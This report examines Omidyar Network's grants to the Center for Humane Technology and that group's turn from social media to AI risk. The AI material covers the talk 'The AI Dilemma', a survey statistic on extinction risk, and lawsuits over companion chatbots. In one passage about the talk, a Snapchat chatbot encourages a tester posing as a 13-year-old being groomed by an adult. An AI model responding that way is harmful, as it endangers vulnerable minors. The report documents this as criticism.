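# Omidyar Network's grants to the Center for Humane Technology

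## The funder, the grantee and the records of the money

Omidyar Network is a philanthropic organisation that Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife Pam set up in 2004. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a charity in San Francisco that campaigns on the harms of digital technology, at first social media and later also artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2017 and 2021 Omidyar Network gave CHT about $1.55 million in four recorded payments. The last recorded payment came before "The AI Dilemma", the talk in which CHT's co-founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, brought their AI campaign to a wide public. Longterm Wiki's online reference page *Center for Humane Technology* dates the talk to March 2023.

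The $1.55 million is a sum of entries from the funder's tax returns, and no single document gives the total. Some entries come from the original returns and others from copies made by other organisations. The only source for the 2021 payment is an aggregator, Grantable. Its profile *Center for Humane Technology*, built from tax filings, shows $800,000 from Omidyar Network's foundation in two grants across 2020 and 2021, and another list accounts for the 2020 half. The end date has better support. Grantable's data run to 2025 and show nothing from the foundation after 2021. Omidyar Network Fund's *Form 990-PF* (2025), the foundation's return for 2022, has no entry for CHT in its alphabetical place between the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Center for Political Accountability.

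### A foundation and a company

Omidyar Network consists of a private foundation, Omidyar Network Fund, and a limited liability company (LLC). Pierre and Pam Omidyar started with a family foundation in 1998. According to InfluenceWatch, a website where the conservative Capital Research Center profiles funders and advocacy groups, they grew frustrated with the rules that bind nonprofits. In 2004 they created the company, and the family foundation became Omidyar Network Fund.

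Omidyar Network's *Who We Are* explains that the foundation makes grants to nonprofits for purposes ranging from research and conferences to general running costs. The foundation also makes program-related investments, the US tax term for loans or share purchases with a mainly charitable purpose. The company invests in start-ups and can also fund nonprofits that are not public charities, such as "social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which may lobby far more freely than charities. CHT is a public charity under section 501(c)(3), so the foundation is its natural source of money within Omidyar Network. Omidyar Network has committed more than $1.94 billion since it began, including at least $739 million in for-profit investments, according to its *Financials*.

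Every private foundation must file a public Form 990-PF each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, giving each grant recipient's name and address and the purpose and amount of the grant. The company has no such duty. Beth Kanter, Omidyar Network's chief advocacy and strategic communications officer, said so when she published a voluntary list of the groups that received company money for advocacy in 2019. CHT is not on the list. This is some evidence that the company did not fund CHT, but the list covers only one year and only advocacy spending. It also includes the Open Technology Institute at New America, a think tank with charitable status that received foundation grants in the same year, so being a charity did not rule out money from the company.

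The foundation's accounts also leave out help in kind. Omidyar Network Fund's *Form 990-PF Return of Private Foundation* (2020), the return for 2017, shows no paid officers and no employees. A subsidiary of the company supplied the staff and paid the legal costs, and affiliates helped with investment management and travel. According to a note to the return, these services were worth $39.9 million and the form does not record them. CHT received some help of this kind. In Axios' *Big money eyes the Big Tech debate* (2018), Paula Goldman, who led Omidyar Network's Tech and Society Solutions Lab, described her team as working with CHT on plans to raise a much larger sum, and a list of grants would not include that staff time.

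Several organisations that began inside Omidyar Network now operate separately. InfluenceWatch counts six spin-offs between 2018 and 2020, including Luminate. Humanity United split off earlier, in 2008, as did Democracy Fund in 2014. These organisations keep their own accounts. Luminate Foundation's *Financial Statements* for 2018 have their own auditors' report, and Luminate publishes its own list of grants and investments. Humanity United's page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings also shows separate accounts, with revenue of $22.7 million in 2024. Any money these organisations gave to CHT would fall outside the $1.55 million.

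### The Center for Humane Technology

CHT traces its origins to 2013, when Harris was a design ethicist at Google and made a presentation there called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". The presentation spread widely, and two TED talks and an interview on *60 Minutes* followed. Time Well Spent, a movement for technology that respects its users' attention, grew out of the talks and the interview. Harris's co-founders included Joe Edelman, a former chief technology officer of CouchSurfing, and James Williams, who had also worked at Google.

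According to CHT's own account, reproduced in Giving Compass' *Center for Humane Technology*, the movement laid the groundwork for an independent charity in 2018. Cause IQ's database profile, *Center for Humane Technology*, gives 2017 as the year of formation. The two dates probably describe different events, since an organisation can exist in law for some months before it has charitable status. Axios reported in February 2018 that Harris's group was still waiting for that status. The group had just announced its first big campaign, "Truth About Tech", with the media watchdog Common Sense.

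Harris ran the organisation at its launch and has been its best-known spokesman. Raskin, an interface designer, founded it with him and co-presented "The AI Dilemma". Daniel Barcay has since taken over day-to-day leadership, and the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) lists him on its website as executive director. On the same page, CHT thanks its lead supporters by showing their logos but gives no amounts, so figures have to come from the funders and the tax authority.

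### From approval to tax return

Omidyar Network does not accept unsolicited proposals. Its programme and policy staff find candidates and lead most individual grant decisions, within multi-year priorities that the executive team has approved. Depending on the size and type of the award, an investment committee that includes board members may also review the decision.

The date of that decision is a poor guide to when the money moved, as a grant from the Ford Foundation, another of CHT's early funders, shows. Ford's database lists a $500,000 grant to CHT, approved in November 2020. The grant's term had started a month earlier, and Ford approved only $250,000 that November, adding the other half in June 2022. Someone who copied the full amount and the approval date would place $250,000 about a year and a half too early.

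Form 990-PF deals with this by separating grants paid during the year from grants approved for future payment. In 2017 Omidyar Network Fund paid $85.7 million and had approved another $14.5 million for future payment. The front page of the same return gives a lower figure, $83.9 million, because the foundation's books count a grant when the foundation commits to it, while the list of recipients counts it when the money is paid. InfluenceWatch's summary table uses the lower number under the heading "Grants Paid". The two figures also differ in later years. Omidyar Network Fund's *Form 990-PF Return of Private Foundation* for 2024 shows $37.7 million in grants on the books and $38.1 million paid.

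A single grant can look like two in InfluenceWatch's yearly lists. In November 2017 the foundation granted $317,906 to DotEveryone, a British group that worked on responsible technology, and paid $242,906 of it before the end of the year. InfluenceWatch lists the remaining $75,000 under 2018, where it looks like a second, smaller grant. So it is safer to speak of four payments to CHT than of four grants, since the equal sums of $400,000 in 2020 and 2021 may be two instalments of one award.

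A search for CHT's name would miss the money in the foundation's 2017 return, because Harris's group used a fiscal sponsor that year. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations for a project that does not yet have charitable status, so that donors can give tax-deductible money to it. The sponsor was Reboot, the nonprofit behind the National Day of Unplugging, and the return lists $300,000 to Reboot, Inc. for "the Time Well Spent project", with no entry for CHT. This arrangement was not unusual. The same return lists $5 million for the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund under the name of the Miami Foundation. Sponsored money can also be counted twice by mistake, once when it reaches the sponsor and again when the sponsor passes it on.

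Misspellings have a similar effect. InfluenceWatch's list for 2020 includes $400,000 for a "Center for Human Technology". The amount and the period fit Grantable's record for CHT. The misspelling may well be InfluenceWatch's own, since its list for 2017 has "Global Wireless" where the foundation's return correctly has Global Witness. The site's political slant matters little here because it copies its figures from public forms, but it makes mistakes in copying them. It also puts the foundation's net assets at the end of 2017 in the row for 2018. Tax numbers would settle most questions of identity, and CHT has one, but the foundation's grants list identifies recipients only by name and address.

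CHT's own Form 990, the return that public charities file, can be checked only roughly against the funder's return, partly because the two organisations use different reporting years. Omidyar Network Fund reports by calendar year, while CHT's fiscal year runs from July to June. Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Line 11B*, a database entry on CHT's early finances, gives revenue of $894,347 for fiscal year 2018. The foundation's payment of $450,000 in calendar 2018 would be about half of that revenue if it arrived by the end of June, and none of it if it arrived later. The IRS also numbers its forms by the year in which a fiscal year begins, so the return for the twelve months to June 2018 is a 2017 form, which some databases file under 2017 and others under 2018. Accounting rules can widen the gap between the two returns, because a charity that receives a firm promise of several years' money may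 have to record all of it as income in the first year.

The more serious limit is that the public version of a charity's Form 990 omits the names of its large contributors, which the charity reports to the IRS on an attachment called Schedule B. Private foundations have to make their contributors' names public. Omidyar Network Fund's 2017 return names the Pierre M Omidyar Trust as the source of 35 gifts, one of which was 1,075,000 eBay shares worth $38.7 million. A reader can therefore trace money from Omidyar's trust to the foundation and from there to a grantee, but cannot trace it back from CHT's return, so every figure for Omidyar Network's support comes from the funder's records. For the year to June 2023, for example, CHT's return reports $9.6 million in contributions but does not list who made them.

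### General operating and project support

Omidyar Network distinguishes general operating support, which a grantee may spend on any part of its work, from project support, which must go to a named project or programme. CHT has received both kinds from other foundations. Hewlett Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* records a twelve-month project grant of $125,000 in September 2018 to bring research about social media and democracy into CHT's plans. Packard Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* records a grant of $600,000 over 36 months from 2025, with $450,000 for general support and $150,000 for a project that maps promising ways to change the course of technology.

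Omidyar Network's purpose is clear for the $150,000, but the $450,000 is unrestricted. It goes into a pool with the Center's other unrestricted donations and pays for salaries, rent, podcasts and whatever else the Center decides to do. Nobody can trace a particular dollar through that pool, and Omidyar Network does not direct it. Omidyar Network states that its grantees have complete control over their programmes and operations, and independence in their priorities and public statements.

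The two kinds of grant differ less in practice than their labels suggest. The 2017 payment through Reboot was formally for a project, but Time Well Spent was all that Harris's group did at the time, so the restriction can hardly have narrowed its choices. Also, if a project grant covers work that CHT would have done anyway, CHT can spend the donations that would have paid for that work on something else.

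CHT spent $570,886 of its $894,347 in fiscal year 2018 and carried the remaining $323,461 forward. A grantee can keep unrestricted money in reserve for years unless the grant agreement sets an end date. The last recorded Omidyar payment was in 2021 and "The AI Dilemma" was in 2023, so it is unlikely that the foundation paid for the talk on purpose. But some of the foundation's money could still have been in CHT's accounts, or could have paid for staff and an audience that the AI campaign later drew on.

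The foundation's returns cannot fill that gap. When a private foundation gives to an organisation that is not a public charity, it has to track and report how the money is spent, which is why the 2017 return shows that DotEveryone had spent $51,779 of its grant by the time of its report in October 2018. The foundation does not have to do this for grants to public charities. Reboot was a public charity in 2017 and CHT became one soon afterwards, so the entries for their grants give only the amount and a short statement of purpose. In InfluenceWatch's copies of the 2018 and 2020 returns, even the purpose is blank.

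## The grants year by year, 2017 to 2021

Four payments make up the $1.55 million. The table gives the recipient and purpose of each as they appear in the records.

| Year | Amount | Named recipient | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $300,000 | Reboot, Inc. | The charitable purposes of the Time Well Spent project | Omidyar Network's 2017 return; InfluenceWatch; Axios |
| 2018 | $450,000 | Center for Humane Technology | None given | InfluenceWatch only |
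| 2019 | None found | – | – | InfluenceWatch |
| 2020 | $400,000 | "Center for Human Technology" | None given | InfluenceWatch; Grantable, within a two-year total |
| 2021 | $400,000, by subtraction | Center for Humane Technology | None given | Grantable only |
| Total | $1,550,000 | | | |

Only the 2017 figure of $300,000, about a fifth of the total, comes from one of the foundation's own returns. InfluenceWatch is the only source for the $450,000 in 2018, and Grantable is the only source for the $400,000 in 2021.

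### The 2017 grant through Reboot

Omidyar Network made its first grant in September 2017. Axios called it a short-term grant that would let Harris's group capitalize on growing interest in the negative effects of tech products. David Katznelson, Reboot's executive director, linked the sponsorship to foundations' growing interest in the group's work.

The $300,000 that Axios reported is the same money as the $300,000 to Reboot in the foundation's return. The amount, year and project match, and Axios names Reboot as the sponsor. Fiscal sponsors usually keep a small percentage for their costs, so Harris's group may have had slightly less than $300,000 to spend.

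Omidyar Network's return for 2017 also lists grants approved but not yet paid at the end of the year. Neither Reboot nor CHT is on that list, so the $450,000 in 2018 was probably a new grant and not a further instalment of the 2017 one. However, the list does not include every promised grant, since it also omits DotEveryone, which was still due to receive $75,000.

### A payment in 2018 and none in 2019

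There are good reasons to trust InfluenceWatch's figure for 2018, although no second source confirms it. The site copied the Reboot grant correctly from the 2017 return. Its totals for the foundation's grants in 2018 and 2019, $92,584,195 and $106,451,114, match to the dollar the audited accounts that Omidyar Network (2020) published, so it evidently worked from real filings. A single entry could still be wrong even if the total is correct, and the site has made such mistakes elsewhere.

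The foundation probably paid the 2018 grant in the second half of the year. The 2018 entry names CHT, not Reboot, as the recipient, and CHT received its tax exemption in June 2018, according to its InfluenceWatch profile. The foundation could have paid CHT directly before then, but it would have had to track the spending, as it did with DotEveryone.

The purpose of the $450,000 is unknown. General operating support appears in only about 40 per cent of the foundation's grants, according to Granted AI, another aggregator of tax filings, so the money may have been restricted to a particular use.

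InfluenceWatch's 2019 list has no entry for CHT, either under its correct name or under the misspelling used in the 2020 list. The 2019 list may be missing an entry, since its grants add up to roughly $102 million, about $4 million less than the total in the audited accounts. But some or all of that gap could come from the difference in timing between grants committed and grants paid.

If the foundation paid CHT nothing in 2019, a shortage of grant money is unlikely to be the reason, because it gave more in grants that year than in any other year in InfluenceWatch's table, which starts in 2004. CHT wasn't short of money either. At the end of June 2019 it had net assets of $1.3 million, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. Neither organisation has explained the gap.

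### The last two payments and the total

The $800,000 on Grantable must be one grant in 2020 and one in 2021. InfluenceWatch lists $400,000 for 2020 under a misspelled name, which leaves $400,000 for 2021. If that entry belongs to another organisation, the split between the two years is unknown, but the $800,000 total still holds because it comes from Grantable.

One check on Grantable is its record for the Ford Foundation, which agrees with Ford's own database on the total and the years.

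Any aggregator that adds a return's grants paid to its grants still owed will count some money twice, first as a promise and a year later as a payment. For example, Intellispect's profile *Omidyar Network Fund Inc* states that the foundation awarded $35,775,697 in its 2022 fiscal year. Omidyar Network's return shows that it paid $30,439,365 that year and still owed $5,336,332 at the end of it, which add up to exactly that total.

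If Grantable counted grants in the same way, CHT's $800,000 could be a single $400,000 award counted twice. This seems unlikely, because Grantable's profile of the funder, *Omidyar Network Fund Inc*, lists the foundation's 2024 giving as $38.1 million, which matches the amount paid and excludes the $2.9 million still owed at the end of that year. The foundation's own 2021 return would confirm whether the award was counted twice.

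Someone who simply added up every figure in these sources would reach $2.25 million:

$300,000 (Axios) + $300,000 (Reboot) + $450,000 (2018) + $400,000 (2020) + $800,000 (2020 and 2021) = $2,250,000

This counts the 2017 grant twice, because Axios and the return describe the same payment. It also counts the 2020 payment twice, because Grantable's $800,000 already includes it. Without the two duplicates, the sum is:

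$300,000 + $450,000 + $800,000 = $1,550,000

CHT's own disclosures confirm that Omidyar Network supported it, but not how much it gave. In October 2021, CHT's website thanked nine lead supporters, including Omidyar Network, according to InfluenceWatch. The date is consistent with a payment in 2021, but an organisation may thank a funder for years after the last payment. The list named Omidyar Network as a whole, so it does not show whether the money came from the foundation or the company.

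### The grants against CHT's income

Omidyar Network's money mattered most at the start. CHT had income of $894,347 in the year to June 2018 and $2,932,088 in the year to June 2019, according to the tax data in InfluenceWatch's profile. The 2018 payment could fall in either year, so it is safer to combine them. Omidyar Network's $750,000 was just under 20 per cent of the two-year total of $3.83 million.

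That percentage is correct only if Reboot passed the full $300,000 on to CHT. Reboot may instead have spent the money on the project directly, in which case it never appeared in CHT's accounts. Adding the $300,000 to CHT's income lowers Omidyar Network's share only slightly, to about 18 per cent. CHT spent only $2.5 million in those two years, and the $750,000 equalled about 30 per cent of that.

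The later payments are usually compared with the $10.0 million in grants that Grantable records for 2020 to 2025. Omidyar Network's $800,000 is 8 per cent of that total, making it the fifth-largest of 61 funders. But Grantable lists no Omidyar money in four of those six years. Two of the four larger funders gave nothing until 2022 or later, so at most two funders on Grantable's list gave CHT more than Omidyar Network did in 2020 and 2021.

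The 8 per cent also overstates Omidyar Network's share of CHT's income, because Grantable captures only part of that income. CHT's income was $9.46 million in the year to June 2023, according to Cause IQ, and $3.58 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. Those two years total $13.0 million, more than Grantable's figure for the whole of 2020 to 2025. Omidyar Network's share of CHT's income over that period must therefore be about 6 per cent or less.

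Aggregators' totals also differ widely. Granted AI lists only $4.1 million in foundation grants to CHT, from 30 funders. The same $800,000 would be almost 20 per cent of that.

### Why Omidyar Network gave

The fullest public explanation comes from Paula Goldman of the Tech and Society Solutions Lab. She spoke to Axios in February 2018, a week after Omidyar Network unveiled the Lab and about five months after the first grant. Goldman argued that technology companies needed a new norm of trying to predict and avoid the harm a product could do to society while they were still designing it. Harris had been making a similar case since his time at Google, so CHT was an obvious group to support.

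Goldman also saw an opportunity to bring in other funders. She said that both donors with links to the tech industry and more traditional philanthropies were interested in CHT. She credited Harris's ability to speak to people inside and outside Silicon Valley, and added, "I've never seen this sort of situation before." CHT was already talking to other organisations about funding, but she would not name them.

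Goldman's team's help with the larger fundraising plan may have been worth more to CHT than the foundation's own grants. Contributions to CHT rose from $878,383 in the year to June 2018 to $2,854,496 the year after. Omidyar Network's $450,000 could account for at most 16 per cent of the higher figure. The tax data don't show how much of the rest her team helped to raise, and CHT was also much better known by then and could take donations in its own name.

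The grants fit a wider change at Omidyar Network. *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World*, a 2019 profile, describes a funder that had spent years promoting the benefits of technology and now also wanted to offset the damage. One of its worries was that technology could worsen tribal instincts and "shred the social fabric", a concern CHT also raised in its campaigning about social media.

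Goldman's early statements don't mention AI as a reason for supporting CHT, so they give no sign that Omidyar Network chose CHT with AI in mind. Omidyar Network was already funding work on AI at the time through other grantees. The foundation's 2017 tax return, for example, lists $500,000 for the AI Now Initiative at New York University.

### Whether the payments stopped after 2021

The foundation's 2022 return does not list CHT in its alphabetical place, but CHT could be listed elsewhere, because the 2017 return files the Center for Media Justice under "The". Grantable also shows no later Omidyar grants to CHT, and it groups grants by recipient, so that result does not depend on alphabetical order.

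The evidence for 2023 and 2024 comes only from Grantable. The evidence for 2024 is fairly good because Grantable has processed the foundation's return for that year and counts 242 grants in it, but its profile of CHT shows none from Omidyar Network.

The records for 2025 are too incomplete to show whether Omidyar Network made a new grant to CHT. Omidyar Network's audited accounts (2026) report $23.5 million in grants awarded that year, but the statement of expenses does not name the recipients. Grantable lists only one grant to CHT for 2025, $50,000 from another funder. It omits the $600,000 that the Packard Foundation lists for the same year, so it could also be missing a new Omidyar grant.

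CHT is also absent from the list of current grants on Omidyar Network's website, whose latest entry dates from 7 March 2024. This is weak evidence about earlier support, because the site lists prior grants separately and a one-year grant from 2022 could have ended before that date. The absence makes a long grant that began in 2022 or 2023 less likely, because the list still includes dozens of awards from those years.

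The website's list probably covers money from the company as well as the foundation, because it includes Loris.ai, a business, and Demand Progress Action, a lobbying group of the kind that Kanter said the company could fund. No source reports a payment from the company to CHT, though none of the tax records above would show one.

Money could also have reached CHT through an intermediary. Omidyar Network often funds projects through sponsors, and its website usually lists both, as in "AI Now, a project of Aspiration". CHT has not needed a sponsor since 2018. A grant from a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants, would be harder to trace because the charity's tax return lists the recipient but not the donor. Two of CHT's largest funders on Grantable's list, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, manage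 many such accounts.

There is no evidence that Omidyar money reached CHT through a donor-advised fund. Omidyar Network Fund answered "No" on its tax return for 2024 when asked whether it had paid into a donor-advised fund over which it or its insiders had advisory privileges. That answer covers only one year and the foundation's own money, so it does not rule out a personal gift from the Omidyars.

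Neither organisation has said why the payments ended. Omidyar Network may have lost interest in CHT, but it was also giving much less overall. Its grants fell 57 per cent, from $73.5 million in 2020 to $31.3 million in 2022, so many grantees must have lost support whatever the foundation thought of their work.

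## From social media to AI, and who paid for the change

During the years of the Omidyar grants, CHT campaigned mainly on social media. In 2018 it launched "Truth About Tech", a campaign on tech addiction, with Common Sense. That August, according to Longterm Wiki, CHT published the Ledger of Harms, an online list of research on the damage that social media may do to attention, mental health and politics. CHT also pressed companies to change their products. According to InfluenceWatch, it claims credit for several changes in 2018, including YouTube's reminders to take a break and Apple's time limits on apps. The claim is hard to check, because the companies faced pressure from many sides that year.

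CHT reached its largest audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary featuring Harris, Raskin and their co-founder Randima Fernando. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later put the film's audience at 100 million.

All of this work rested on the argument that companies that sell advertising earn more the longer people use their products, so they design feeds and notifications to hold attention. Outrage, social comparison and extreme content hold attention well, so users see more of them, even though nobody at the company set out to cause harm. If this is right, treating addiction or misinformation as separate problems will not work unless the business model changes.

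Researchers have mainly objected that the measured harm is small. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that such averages mix social media with television and other screen use, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. The Center for Humane Technology's *Team and Board* page lists Haidt among its allies and advisers. Both sides relied mostly on correlations, which can't show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more.

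### "The AI Dilemma"

Harris dates CHT's turn to AI to January 2023, when people inside the AI labs called him and Raskin, according to The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). The callers said competition between the companies was out of control and asked for help raising awareness. Harris first thought that plenty of people had already worked on AI safety for a decade. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said those people's policy papers were not turning into action. He and Raskin then interviewed what he calls the top 100 people in AI and turned the results into a presentation.

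They gave the talk to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the podcast description in TED Tech's *The AI Dilemma*. The recorded version is from a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma* reproduces the video's description, which also urges viewers to ask their political representatives for hearings on AI risk. Upcarta's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) dates the video's public release to 5 April. A few podcast episodes later, it had more than 1.6 million YouTube views, according to the Center for Humane Technology.

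In The Singju Post's transcript of the talk, Harris calls social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because a fairly simple AI chooses which video or post a user sees next. He blames that AI for addiction, polarisation and fake news, and concludes that humanity lost that first contact. The second contact is with generative models, which create text, images and sound. Raskin explains that since 2017 researchers have been able to treat almost anything as a language, including images, computer code and DNA, so an advance in one field now helps all the others. He adds that models gain abilities such as arithmetic as they grow, and that their developers can't predict when.

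The speakers described the danger in three rules: a new technology creates new responsibilities; if it gives people power, it starts a race; and if nobody coordinates the race, it ends in tragedy. As evidence of a race, Harris pointed out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook had taken four and a half years. Microsoft was building a chatbot into Windows, and Snapchat had added one to its app, which had many young users. Raskin tested Snapchat's chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old who was being groomed by an adult, and the chatbot responded with encouragement.

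Harris asked companies to slow the public release of large language models, but not to stop research on them. He wanted developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. Raskin passed on proposals from others that developers should know who their customers are and be liable if a model leaks and someone misuses it. He also imagined a televised discussion between the heads of the labs and safety experts. Harris and Raskin answered the objection that a slowdown would help China by saying that Chinese developers were learning from American releases, and that reckless deployment would weaken the United States from within.

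Harris said that "all the top AI safety people" he knew wanted slower deployment. People who work on AI safety are more likely than other AI researchers to favour a slowdown, so their agreement is weaker support than it sounds.

CHT makes almost the same argument about competition in AI as it made about social media. It argues that no company can stop alone without falling behind, that nobody intends the harm, and that the best time to act is before society depends on the product. But advertising and attention, which were central to CHT's case against social media, play only a small part in its case against AI. Harris said the new models weren't optimising for anything in particular, and that the danger came from their abilities and the speed of their release. CHT returns to attention only in discussing what Raskin called a race to intimacy, in which companies compete to supply a user's closest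 companion.

The remedy also changes. While a social media company could drop advertising and redesign its feed, an AI company can't end a race by changing its own product. Harris therefore called for a negotiated agreement, which he compared to nuclear de-escalation.

### The extinction statistic

Near the start of the talk, Harris said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. He asked whether anyone would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He repeated the figure near the end, although he and Raskin had also said that the talk was not about an "AGI apocalypse", in which AI becomes smarter than humans and kills them.

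The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. Only some of them received the question that Harris used, which asked what probability they put on "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 162 people answered the question, which is 22 per cent of the respondents and less than 4 per cent of those contacted.

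Harris left out "disempowerment", so his version counts some people who expect humanity to survive without power as expecting extinction. He also used the higher of two results. AI Impacts asked another group the same question without the words about control, and the median of their 149 answers was 5 per cent. Extinction from any AI-related cause can't be less likely than extinction from loss of control alone, so the two medians are inconsistent. AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be due to chance, or that a more specific story may sound more plausible.

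Responses from a larger group support Harris's "half". When AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, 48 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, but a quarter put that chance at zero.

A year later, in late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked the same question about control in a survey of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. The median of the 661 answers was again 10 per cent. The version without the words about control again had a median of 5 per cent, from 1,321 answers. But on the broader question about long-run effects, the share giving at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent.

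Harris described the survey roughly correctly, but the comparison with aircraft engineers gives its numbers too much authority. Engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from tests and accident records, and AI researchers have nothing similar for extinction. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting and that wording strongly affects the answers. For example, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also reports that many AI experts know little about basic AI safety concepts. These problems make the survey's estimates less reliable, but they don't show that the true risk is below 10 per cent.

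Later research has not replaced these surveys. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but the results were still unpublished when Katja Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about a much lower threshold, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level by 2030 if the world carried on as usual.

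*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey for its human answers. It asked 241 language models the version of the question that leaves out the words about control, and their median answer was 10 per cent. This does little to confirm Harris's figure, because the models probably learned from text that discusses these surveys.

### Critics of the talk

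The journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris about "AI Doomsday" in a 2023 interview, which the Center for Humane Technology rebroadcast on its podcast. Other critics worried that warnings about future catastrophe distracted from present harms. Harris signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues criticized the letter on these grounds in March 2023, arguing that companies were already exploiting workers and concentrating power.

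They were criticising the letter, but their objection also applies to parts of the talk. Harris told the audience that he and Raskin were not talking about bias, fairness, the automation of jobs or deepfakes, although they had spent several minutes on cloned voices and fake videos.

Raskin expected people to ask for proof of harm, and said in the talk that, as with social media, it would be hard to show that a particular post caused a particular harm. That may be true, but it also makes the claim hard to disprove. CHT later devoted a podcast episode to five "myths" about AI that it thought were hindering progress.

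### Liability, product design and lawsuits

CHT's later work on chatbots better answers the complaint about present harms because it concerns injuries to particular people. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. CHT gave technical advice to the families' side in both cases but was not a party to either. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and treated the chatbot app as a product for her claims about its design. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so that case won't produce a final ruling on whether the app is a product.

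The lawsuits fit CHT's policy proposals. In 2024 its policy director, Casey Mock, set out a plan to use product liability law to encourage safer AI, according to CHT. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, which gives it a reason to test the product before release. The plan is a more modest version of the demand in the talk that developers prove their models safe, and courts can apply product liability law without an agreement between competing companies.

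In the mission statement on its Charity Navigator profile, CHT now calls for liability, duties of care and whistleblower protections to apply to AI. It also wants companies to design for users' well-being and not only for engagement or growth, much as it had demanded of social media companies. Raskin and Fernando presented seven principles of humane technology in a podcast episode on product design, according to CHT.

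Harris still puts incentives at the centre of his case. In late 2025 he argued on *The Diary of a CEO*, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that anyone who knows the incentives can know something about the future they lead to. He again described the AI behind social media as humanity's first contact. In March 2026 he discussed *The AI Doc*, a new documentary, with the podcaster Nate Hagens, who said CHT had completely shifted its attention towards AI safety.

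### Who paid for the change

The talk itself seems to have cost CHT little, since CHT spent slightly less that year than the year before, according to its tax data on ProPublica. The figure for 2025 comes from GiveRadar, a charity database.

| Year to June | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5.25 million | $3.40 million | $3.18 million |
| 2021 | $3.50 million | $3.03 million | $3.65 million |
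| 2022 | $2.33 million | $3.36 million | $2.62 million |
| 2023 | $9.46 million | $3.32 million | $8.76 million |
| 2024 | $3.58 million | $6.33 million | $6.01 million |
| 2025 | $5.8 million | – | – |

CHT could therefore shift its focus from social media to AI within its ordinary budget, using its reserves and any unrestricted donations it received that year. The larger sums paid for the work that followed. Spending almost doubled in the year to June 2024, and CHT covered a $2.7 million deficit with money it had saved the year before.

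Income had fallen for two years before it quadrupled in the fiscal year of the talk. The talk probably contributed to the rise, but it took place on 9 March, with less than four months of the fiscal year left, and the returns don't show when each gift arrived. A large audience doesn't always bring in money. CHT's income fell by a third in the fiscal year that *The Social Dilemma* came out, in September 2020. Income averaged about $3.7 million in the three years to June 2022 and about $6.3 million in the three years after that.

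The table below lists the main recorded grants since 2023. The Future of Life Institute and the Packard Foundation published records of their own grants, and the other entries come from Grantable.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Stated purpose | Names AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2023 | $500,000 | AI policy work and "messaging cohesion" | Yes |
| Porticus North America Foundation | 2023 | $300,000 | Core mission support and "The AI Dilemma" | In part |
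| John Sperling Foundation | 2024 | $100,000 | Election integrity and AI work | In part |
| Lavin Family Foundation | 2023 | $1,000,000 | Science and technology | No |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2023 | $752,912 | Sciences | No |
| National Philanthropic Trust | 2023 | $500,000 | Public, societal benefit | No |
| Oregon Community Foundation | 2023 | $400,000 | Science, technology and maths | No |
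| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $600,000 | General support and a project on technology | No |

The three grants that name AI total $900,000, but two also cover other work, and only the Future of Life Institute's was specifically for AI. That grant, published in October 2023, was partly for "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community", where "xrisk" means existential risk, such as human extinction. This places CHT in a movement whose main fear is existential risk, which the talk had described as real but not its subject.

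The institute says it recommended $500,000. A payment of that size would have put it in the top ten on Grantable's list of funders, but it is not among the 25 largest. It may have paid through another charity on the list, in which case adding the two amounts would count the money twice.

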